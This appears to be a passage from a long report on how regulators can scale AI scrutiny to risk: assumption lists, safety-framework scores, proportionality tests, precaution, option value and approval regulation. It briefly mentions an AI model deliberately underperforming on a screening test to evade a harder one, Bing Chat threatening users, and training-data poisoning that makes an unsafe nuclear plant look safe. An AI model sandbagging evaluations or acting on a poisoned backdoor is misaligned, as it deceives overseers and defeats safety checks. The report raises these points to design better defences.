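They would still have developers run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results are informative, but developers couldn't cite them as proof of safety. The lists would be public except where publication might help an attacker.

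Barnett and Thiergart propose a halt that goes further than the moderate view. Work on a high-risk system would stop unless reviewers judged that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They say several of the assumptions about autonomous AI don't meet this standard, so a regulator that applied the rule today would probably have to stop work on the most advanced models.

Governments have taken up parts of the idea. The closest match is probably the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs it agrees to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for judging a model's risks acceptable. The company also agrees to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to listing the assumptions behind it.

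Companies have moved less in their own published policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions that its protections against losing control of a model rely on. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that such protections depend on assumptions, for instance about what a model is inclined to do, but it did not spell them out for each protection.

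Other criteria bear on particular assumptions in Barnett and Thiergart's list, and here the companies differ widely.

| Assumption | What the scorers looked for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | All 12 at 10% or less |
| Testers draw out a model's full ability | Reasons to think their methods are thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
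| Tests are frequent enough to catch precursors | A commitment to regular testing | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven companies 10% or less |
| Developers track what makes models more capable | An account of how later improvements to a finished model affect test results | Anthropic and Microsoft 50%, seven companies 10% or less |

The median company scored 18% overall. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall can't be due to missing science. But Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies also revise these documents, so individual scores go out of date.

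### Rules that produce evidence

A regulator that scales scrutiny to the stakes must estimate the stakes, and it may have little evidence about a new technology. Some politicians and researchers conclude that it should wait. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats missing evidence as a reason to pass rules that produce it, rather than a reason to wait. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to release it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A government that waits for such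 evidence to appear by itself may wait indefinitely.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

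They list 15 process duties that governments could impose without first agreeing on which risks matter most. The duties include registering advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments, monitoring models after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These duties are mostly scrutiny rather than restriction.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, because the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which require skilled people and access to the model. They reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome of the proposed measures, though smaller companies may not have.

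Critics also fear that the information companies hand over will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a good answer to critics who fear what the evidence will reveal, but not to those who expect officials to misread it.

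Someone could consistently support both camps' positions. Casper and colleagues quote a group of 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, but few of the 15 duties commit a government to much.

When Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States had fully implemented only one of the 15 measures, a national AI institute. Three states have since passed laws that impose several of the others on large developers.

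- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The frameworks must also cover models that a company uses only internally, Stelling and colleagues note.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
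- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Californian law lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little and could undo some of the law's benefit. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Independent audits could help if auditors examine whether the safety measures work. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic had outsiders check only whether it had followed its own procedures.

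New York's revenue threshold is also only a rough guide to the stakes, since a small company can build a dangerous system. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power by arguing that governments may have no better proxy until they can evaluate models well themselves. This defence works for process duties, where a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork, but it would be much weaker for a ban.

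### Grading systems by the consequences of failure

Older safety standards scale scrutiny by sorting systems into grades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down an overheating reactor vessel, may fail between one in 100 and one in 10 of the times it is needed. At the highest level, it must fail fewer than one in 10,000 times.

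DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have and sets a number of objectives for each grade. For some objectives, someone other than the developer of an item must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of which need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
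| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At the top of the scale, from level C to level A, higher stakes mainly change who does the checking. The number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that need an independent checker rises from 5 to 30.

One weakness of grading is that engineers have to assign the grade before they know how the system will behave. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. That optimistic assumption about how well pilots would supervise MCAS lowered its grade. A regulator that scales scrutiny to the stakes should first scrutinise the assumptions that keep the estimated stakes low.

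The same problem can arise under the FDA's approach to AI in drug development. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency proposed judging "model risk" by the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose without being monitored in hospital. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer separately tests a sample of vials before releasing a batch, which reduces the model's influence and brings the risk down to medium.

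The separate test of the vials doesn't depend on the AI model, but a human who reviews the model's output may be much less independent. If the FDA applied this method to the tumour program, the company could argue that the radiologist's review reduces the program's influence, so it needs less evidence. But if radiologists tend to accept the program's output, its influence is high whatever the instructions for use require. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of human oversight to the level of risk, with closer involvement for riskier systems, but this makes systems safer only where the humans can spot the errors.

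In March 2026, the safety consultancy Adelard wrote two reports advising Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). One of them, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems*, rates the risk of an AI system partly by its autonomy: low if it only informs or advises, medium if it has limited control, and high if it acts entirely by itself. A system that only advises can still be high-risk if it could mislead operators during a critical operation.

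A second scale rates risk by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily someone could detect it. If monitors or operators would soon notice the failure, the risk is low for a minor effect on safety and medium for a significant one. If the failure could go unnoticed, as when an output is plausible but wrong, the risk is medium for a minor effect and high for a significant one. Adelard warns that operators can't recognise some AI failures, so a safety case can't assume that they will intervene.

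Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this scale because it may be very hard to estimate how often an AI system will meet a situation unlike its training data. The scale can therefore rank systems when the probability of failure is unknown, but it can't distinguish a system that fails often from one that rarely does.

The older standards, if applied strictly, would keep AI out of many nuclear systems. For the most critical aircraft functions, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. No one can test a system for that long, so engineers rely heavily on understanding how it works, and they don't understand trained models that well. Adelard's other report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional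 software.

The firm nevertheless sees two ways to use AI. Engineers can surround the AI component with simpler devices that keep its outputs within safe limits, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby also favour. (Their agreement is not independent support, because Adelard's work builds on a 2021 report of which Bloomfield was first author.) An operator can also argue that the AI removes more risk than it adds. For example, using a robot that sometimes makes mistakes may still be safer than sending a person into a highly radioactive building. British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and Adelard thinks an imperfect AI system could meet that test if the overall risk is tolerable.

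ONR tried out some of these ideas with nuclear companies over seven months, using two proposed applications that analyse images. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR found no fundamental reason why the designs would conflict with existing rules, though it stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. For now, it expects each application to need its own evidence plan, proportionate to the system's role and the risk it adds. It also suggests extra protective measures early in operation, until operators understand the risks better. One aim of the project was to speed up the use of AI, and ONR wants to move gradually from uses with little autonomy to more ambitious ones. Proportionality can therefore also be a reason for a regulator to ask for less.

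### The EU proportionality test

EU law requires measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced, and companies can challenge those that aren't. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for systemic risks, so the AI Office needs to know how much testing it can lawfully demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine the three conditions in their *Science* article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity.

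An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and his co-authors suggest four criteria: an evaluation should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, concern the specific risk, and follow sound measurement practice. Even a realistic test would fail the second criterion if every model passed it.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of its information. To judge this balance, the regulator can consider how risky the model seems, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and how large the company is.

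Mougan and colleagues illustrate the conditions with the risk that a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluation methods.

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run, but real attackers get no such hints.
- BountyBench comes closer to the way security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, so it can show how far a model gets. Testers have to set up and coordinate several systems to use it.
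- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results more reliable statistically. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

All three can count as necessary, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides with less burden. The choice therefore depends on the balance between information and burden. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require the more demanding methods only if there are signs of higher risk. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when testers point to the code that contains it, the model is unlikely to exploit it without that help. If the model succeeds, the regulator has learned little about real attacks and needs a harder test.

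As a hypothetical example of this approach, suppose a regulator must assess 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A cheap test costs 1 unit per model and flags 9 of the dangerous models, along with 21 harmless ones. An expensive test costs 20 units per model and catches 90% of the dangerous models it is used on. Giving every model the expensive test would cost 2,000 units and catch 9 dangerous models on average. Giving it only to the 30 flagged models would cost 700 units in total, including the cheap tests, but would catch only about 8.1 dangerous models if the two tests' errors are unrelated. The regulator would save nearly two-thirds of the cost and miss about one more dangerous model.

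The two tests together can't catch more dangerous models than the cheap one flags, however good the expensive one is. It is therefore important to check the cheap test for optimistic assumptions. A model that deliberately underperforms on it would pass as harmless and never reach the test most likely to expose it. The regulator could guard against this by also giving the expensive test to a few randomly chosen models that the cheap one had cleared.

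The cheap test may also be inconclusive for the strongest models of late 2026, because they would probably succeed at many tasks with such generous hints. It would be more useful for sorting the many weaker models.

Mougan and colleagues connect their approach to the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities. They give considerable weight to continuing evaluations until the regulator is adequately confident in its estimate of the risk. How much confidence is adequate, and how much burden it justifies, remains a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has good methods for comparing the information from different evaluations. They also consider a company's size when weighing the burden. That makes sense for fairness, but it departs from scaling scrutiny to the stakes, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

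### Reducing scrutiny as experience grows

A regulator can also vary its scrutiny over time. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the system has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

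The pilot also limits the possible damage, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose. A new prescription also depends on the system's judgement that the patient has acne and that the treatment is appropriate.

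If physicians reviewed the first 100 patients and found no errors, Utah could be 95% confident that the system makes errors with fewer than about 3% of similar patients, assuming the physicians would have recognised any error. If they found none among 500, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. That may be enough for an acne cream, since most mistakes would cause irritation or delay a better treatment. If one error in a thousand patients would be unacceptable for a drug, physicians would have to review about 3,000 patients without finding an error before Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was lower than that.

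## The case for refusing approval until safety is shown

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the cost asymmetry. They think that when the worst outcome is catastrophic or irreversible, a regulator should refuse approval until the developer has shown that its assumptions are true.

The arithmetic already supports refusal in some cases. For the tumour program, refusing at once was the best choice when the chance of a false assumption was above about 9%. Defenders of refusal doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities for the worst hazards, so they look for rules that don't require them.

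### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In the tumour example, a false approval loses 100 units and running the trial loses 0.5. The worst outcome is −100 if the regulator approves at once, and −100.5 if it runs the trial first, because the trial may miss the fault. Refusal counts as zero, so it is the maximin choice, even if the chance of a false assumption is one in a million.

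Maximin therefore rules out scrutiny as well as approval. Even a trial that never missed a fault would have a worst outcome of −0.5, the cost of running it, which is worse than the zero for refusal. This is awkward for anyone who started from the idea that questions take little effort and are worth asking. The result depends on counting refusal as zero. If a hospital has so few radiologists that some scans go unread without the program, refusal has a bad worst case too, and maximin might favour approval.

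*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) applies the rule to AI. Tokson is replying to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* against restricting AI on the basis of extinction risks that nobody can quantify. He points out that governments already act on risks they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. If a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he thinks policymakers may choose the policy with the best worst case instead of waiting for better numbers.

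Tokson wants "meaningful regulation", a milder conclusion than maximin might suggest. He calls SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, a small step in the right direction. It would have set basic safety requirements for advanced models, whereas strict maximin could favour banning them. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms, although maximin does not involve that comparison.

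This argument is in some tension with another of Tokson's. He thinks people can roughly estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that humanity then dies out. For example, invented probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% give a 5% risk. But the more a regulator trusts such an estimate, the less reason it has to use maximin, which ignores probabilities. A 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution even without that rule.

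### Conditions for a defensible precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use a common version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that international law obliges states to act on this principle against the risk of human extinction from AI. But this version doesn't specify which measures to take, so a duty to report incidents might satisfy it as well as a ban would.

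In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stronger version based on maximin, but only under four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls and adds the fourth.

- Decision-makers lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
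- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Suppose a company wants an AI model to decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Nobody can say how often the model will meet a situation unlike its training data. A conventional system already does the job well, so there is little to gain. A failure could release radiation in ways that engineers understand. All four conditions hold, so a regulator could reasonably refuse approval without estimating the probability of failure. The tumour program fails at least two conditions, because a trial can measure how often radiologists catch its mistakes, and patients have a lot to gain from better detection.

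The most advanced general models are a harder case, partly because of the second condition. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. Anyone who believes those figures will find it hard to dismiss the gains, but may still think avoiding a catastrophe matters more.

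In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel argues that a regulator applying the principle must specify how serious a harm has to be, how much evidence of it is enough, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle doesn't also forbid it, and efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. The consistency requirement is Steel's reply to critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argue that precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself.

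A rule that regulators should refuse any AI system with a scientifically plausible way of killing many people seems to require refusing one that balances the electricity supply, because it could cause a long, deadly blackout. But if operators can't keep the grid stable without the system, refusal could cause the same blackout, so the rule can't consistently recommend it. If they can, the regulator should still ask whether a simple device that blocks dangerous commands would give the same protection at less cost. Steel's conditions therefore support outright refusal in fewer cases than the rule seems to.

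### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

A common objection is that anyone can block a system by describing a large enough disaster. This also applies to the earlier arithmetic. If L is a billion units and the benefit is 5, a regulator with no further evidence should approve only if the chance of a false assumption is below about five in a billion, and no developer could show that an assumption is that certain. Maximin is even more vulnerable because it doesn't use probabilities at all.

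Ord and colleagues reply that far-fetched disasters are as likely without an act as with it, but the regulator must still decide which disasters are far-fetched. If it ignored every risk below a fixed level, such as one in a million, the ignored risks could add up. For example, if it approved 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 900 in a million. A developer could also get under the limit by splitting one risky product into several applications.

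Gardiner and Steel avoid this problem by judging a danger on the evidence for it instead of setting a minimum probability. Gardiner requires realistic outcomes, and one of Steel's versions requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, similarly warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response. They want regulators who consider the worst case to also consider how people would respond to it.

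But this filter can exclude real dangers. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If a regulator insists on a complete account of how a disaster would happen, that account may not be available until the disaster has happened. Requiring a credible route to the harm, with evidence for the main steps, seems more sensible than requiring proof of every step.

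*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of extinction from AI are far from tiny. Tokson reads one survey as showing that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of this risk consider its probability unclear rather than high.

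### The value of waiting

Another argument for refusal comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers land that a society can either develop or preserve. Development is hard to undo, while preservation leaves the choice open until people know more about what the land is worth. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while learning more quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher show that it matters even to someone who cares only about the average result.

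Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a regulator is considering the effects over the next two years. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and brings benefits of 10 units a year, and a 10% chance that criminals will use it to do 60 units of damage a year. By the end of the first year, everyone will know which is true, whether or not the developer has published. Publication is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units a year on average.

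| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to withdraw | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Publish now, and withdraw later if harmful | 3 | 9 | 12 |

If the model can't be withdrawn once it is published, waiting is better, even though publishing has a positive average value in each year. If nobody learned anything in the first year, waiting would be worth only 3, the average value of publishing in the second year. Learning raises the value of waiting to 9, so the quasi-option value is 6.

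The last row shows how much the argument depends on irreversibility. If the developer could withdraw the model, publishing at once would be best. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). But a hospital can stop using a tumour program at any time, so there is less reason to wait.

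Refusing approval can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while a regulator waits for evidence doesn't benefit from a later approval, and a small developer may go bankrupt in the meantime. The size of the lost benefit can change whether waiting is the better choice. If a harmless model brought 15 units a year instead of 10, publishing at once would be worth 15 in total and waiting 13.5.

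Waiting also helps only if someone learns something, and much of what people know about an AI system comes from using it. If nobody in the original example learns anything unless the model is in use, waiting is worth 3 and publishing at once is worth 6. The developer could instead run a pilot, keeping the weights private and giving a tenth of the expected users access through its own servers. If the pilot costs 1 unit, brings a tenth of the usual average value and reveals whether the model is harmful, the total is 0.3 − 1 + 9 = 8.3, which is higher than either alternative.

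Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds is greater than the pilot's cost. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because it can also make waiting more valuable.

Tewari also finds that rapid progress can be a reason to delay. For a company that would learn nothing from using a system early, faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to adopting now if the company's chance of adopting later exceeds the share of future improvements that a system installed today could absorb. An 80% chance and a 50% share would meet this condition.

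In this model, a company can lose at most what the pilot cost, but a failed pilot in a hospital could kill someone. A regulator therefore has to limit the possible harm, as Utah did by restricting its prescribing pilot to a short list of acne treatments. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a small pilot may be too dangerous.

### Approval regulation

Drug regulators already refuse approval by default. Under this system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm can go ahead. The burden of proof is on the developer, because a product with missing or inconclusive evidence stays off the market.

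Carpenter and Ezell think the testing requirement and the power to refuse reinforce each other. The regulator can insist on particular methods because the firm needs its approval. The firm runs more tests than it otherwise would, and a firm that plans to seek approval for other products later has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Most of the expense comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

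Firms have less reason to finish their research once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. The same could happen with AI systems if regulators approve them first and expect the evidence afterwards.

It is less clear that approval regulation would work for the most advanced AI models, which differ from drugs in several ways that Carpenter and Ezell discuss.

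| | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The product | A molecule with a fixed identity | A model that others can modify after release |
| The harms | Mostly known and measurable, such as liver damage | Partly unknown, and testers tend to look for those they have already imagined |
| The tests | Regulators know which trials are taking place | Developers' disclosures are inconsistent and incomplete |
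| Before release | A rejected drug usually stays on the shelf | Someone could steal an unreleased model |
| The developers | Mostly well known | Mostly well known, but falling costs could add many small ones |

Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether the approach can work. Testing could improve, and operators of large data centres could help regulators detect unreported training. Rules that produce evidence, such as those Casper and colleagues propose, might also help.

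These differences matter much less for a system with a narrow purpose. The tumour program has an identifiable maker and one main kind of error, which a trial can count. Approval regulation therefore works best for systems like this one, which often don't meet Gardiner's conditions for refusing approval without a calculation. Catastrophic risks from general models meet those conditions more easily, but a regulator would struggle to say what would prove such models safe.

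### Language models in nuclear licensing

In nuclear power, the burden of proof has long been on the operator, which must show that it understands and controls a plant's risks. Several companies now want language models to draft the documents operators use to show this. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against the practice by challenging several assumptions behind it.

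- **Licensing is mainly paperwork.** Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the documents record a process in which engineers identify hazards, compare designs and work out why a plant is safe. If a model writes the argument, the engineers may never acquire that understanding. In one Microsoft demonstration, the user asks a model to explain a diagram from a licence application, which a qualified engineer shouldn't need to do.

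- **A model trained on old applications can write reliable new ones.** Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test of short factual questions in which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. They also cite NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write safety arguments properly. The researchers doubt that a model trained to produce similar-sounding text will find new ways in which an argument could be wrong.

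- **Expert reviewers will catch the mistakes.** Convincing text with subtle errors is difficult to check, and automation bias makes reviewers more likely to trust it.

- **Drafting with AI saves time.** Guerra and Khlaaf expect that careful checking would take longer than writing the documents without AI. They point to a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

- **The models are secure.** An attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that it makes an unsafe plant look safe. Sensitive information about reactor designs or nuclear fuel could also leak and help someone to build weapons.

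The accuracy and productivity figures are out of date because they come from 2024 and early 2025 models. Guerra and Khlaaf compare the scores on factual questions with the 95–99% reliability they say nuclear systems need, but the two percentages measure different things. Their argument about understanding is stronger, because an operator with a perfect draft could still be unable to explain why its plant is safe.

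On the other side, drafting takes up a lot of scarce experts' time. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a blog post that is partly critical of using AI for this work, calls drafting a "genuine bottleneck". The post describes a more recent demonstration by the US Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and a start-up called Everstar. In one day, their AI system, Gordian, turned an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of a licence application, which would usually take a human team four to six weeks.

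Gordian started from an existing safety analysis, which answers part of Guerra and Khlaaf's objection. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long its draft takes to check. Four to six weeks is 20 to 30 working days, so the saving disappears if Gordian's draft takes 19 to 29 working days longer to check than a human team's would. If all the checking were extra, that would mean checking only about 7 to 11 pages a day. The demonstration doesn't show how long a proper check takes.

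The department also plans to have a second AI system judge whether the documents are ready to submit. If both systems make the same mistakes, the second check could add little. According to the blog post, a human expert will also read the final text, but there should be formal records of which model wrote each section and whether anyone has changed that model's settings. The post also reports that some people already use AI agents to write compliance documents without understanding the details of their own facilities. A regulator could guard against this by asking the operator's engineers to defend the safety argument in person, without the model's help.

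### Irreversible release and the power to stop

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and made recommendations on each. The gaps include a lack of evidence of safety before release, a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but the committee points out that the institute isn't a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access before release. The committee also suggests that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

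In September the British government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed the same thing, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. On November 30, however, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, and he called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented these principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and they don't specify who would have the legal power to stop a system.

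The case for waiting is weaker when a system can be stopped after approval. In the two-year example, publishing at once became the best choice when the developer could withdraw the model. But no one can remove published weights from the computers of people who have already downloaded them, so any protection has to come before release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety.

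Britain would find it hard to enforce such a rule alone, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. But British regulators can still decide whether a hospital or a nuclear plant may use a model, wherever it was made.

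## The case that delay and refusal also cost lives

The calculations so far have assumed that refusing a system does no harm. Some critics of precaution object that this omits deaths, because refusal leaves people with whatever they were using before, which may be more dangerous than the new system.

The tumour program and a radiologist together miss one tumour in 100 if the company's assumption about radiologists is true, and five if it is false. If radiologists working alone miss 12 in 100 (also an invented number), approval would be right even if the assumption is false. A regulator that exposed the error and refused the program would leave seven more tumours in every 100 undetected.

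These critics think the cost asymmetry is often an illusion that arises because one kind of victim is easier to see. The people harmed by a wrongly approved product can be identified and have something to blame. When a regulator wrongly refuses a product, people keep dying of the cancers or car crashes it could have prevented, and nobody records their deaths as the result of a decision.

### Risks on every side

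The best-known version of this objection is in Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein criticizes a strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating any plausible danger to people or nature, even if the evidence is weak and the remedy expensive. He argues that this rule is incoherent because every option carries risks, so the rule forbids them all, including doing nothing.

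*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) explains how a protective measure can kill. It may take away a benefit, as when long testing keeps a good drug from patients. It may also push people towards a substitute with its own risks. A country that bans nuclear power, for instance, will probably burn more coal. Policy analysts call it a risk-risk tradeoff when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Ground-level ozone harms people's health, but there is evidence that it also reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so the strong precautionary principle seems to require both regulating ozone strictly and not regulating it at all.

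Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a new drug's side effects weigh more with them than the cures it would bring. They also judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and plane crashes are easier to recall than deaths in heat waves.

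Regulators can make the same mistake with a new technology. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) describes the laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars. Officials were worried about runaway horses. The rule held cars to walking pace and gave pedestrians no reason to learn how to behave around fast traffic.

Sunstein's argument defeats a general rule of refusal, but it doesn't show that any particular refusal is wrong. Even when both options carry risks, one can be far more dangerous, and a regulator can compare them. Sunstein wants regulators to make such comparisons with all the risks in view, and he considers underregulation a serious problem too. He also proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. That is close to Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, so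 the two disagree less than one would expect about an AI system that might kill millions. Sunstein's objection has more force for cars and medical software, where regulators can estimate the risks on both sides.

### Waiting for safer cars

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him.

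RAND's 2017 study *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* uses a computer model to project road deaths under different rules for allowing driverless cars. It compares a rule that allows them once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model covers 500 scenarios for when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

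Kalra and Groves found that the lenient rule saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they explored, and in the long term under all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

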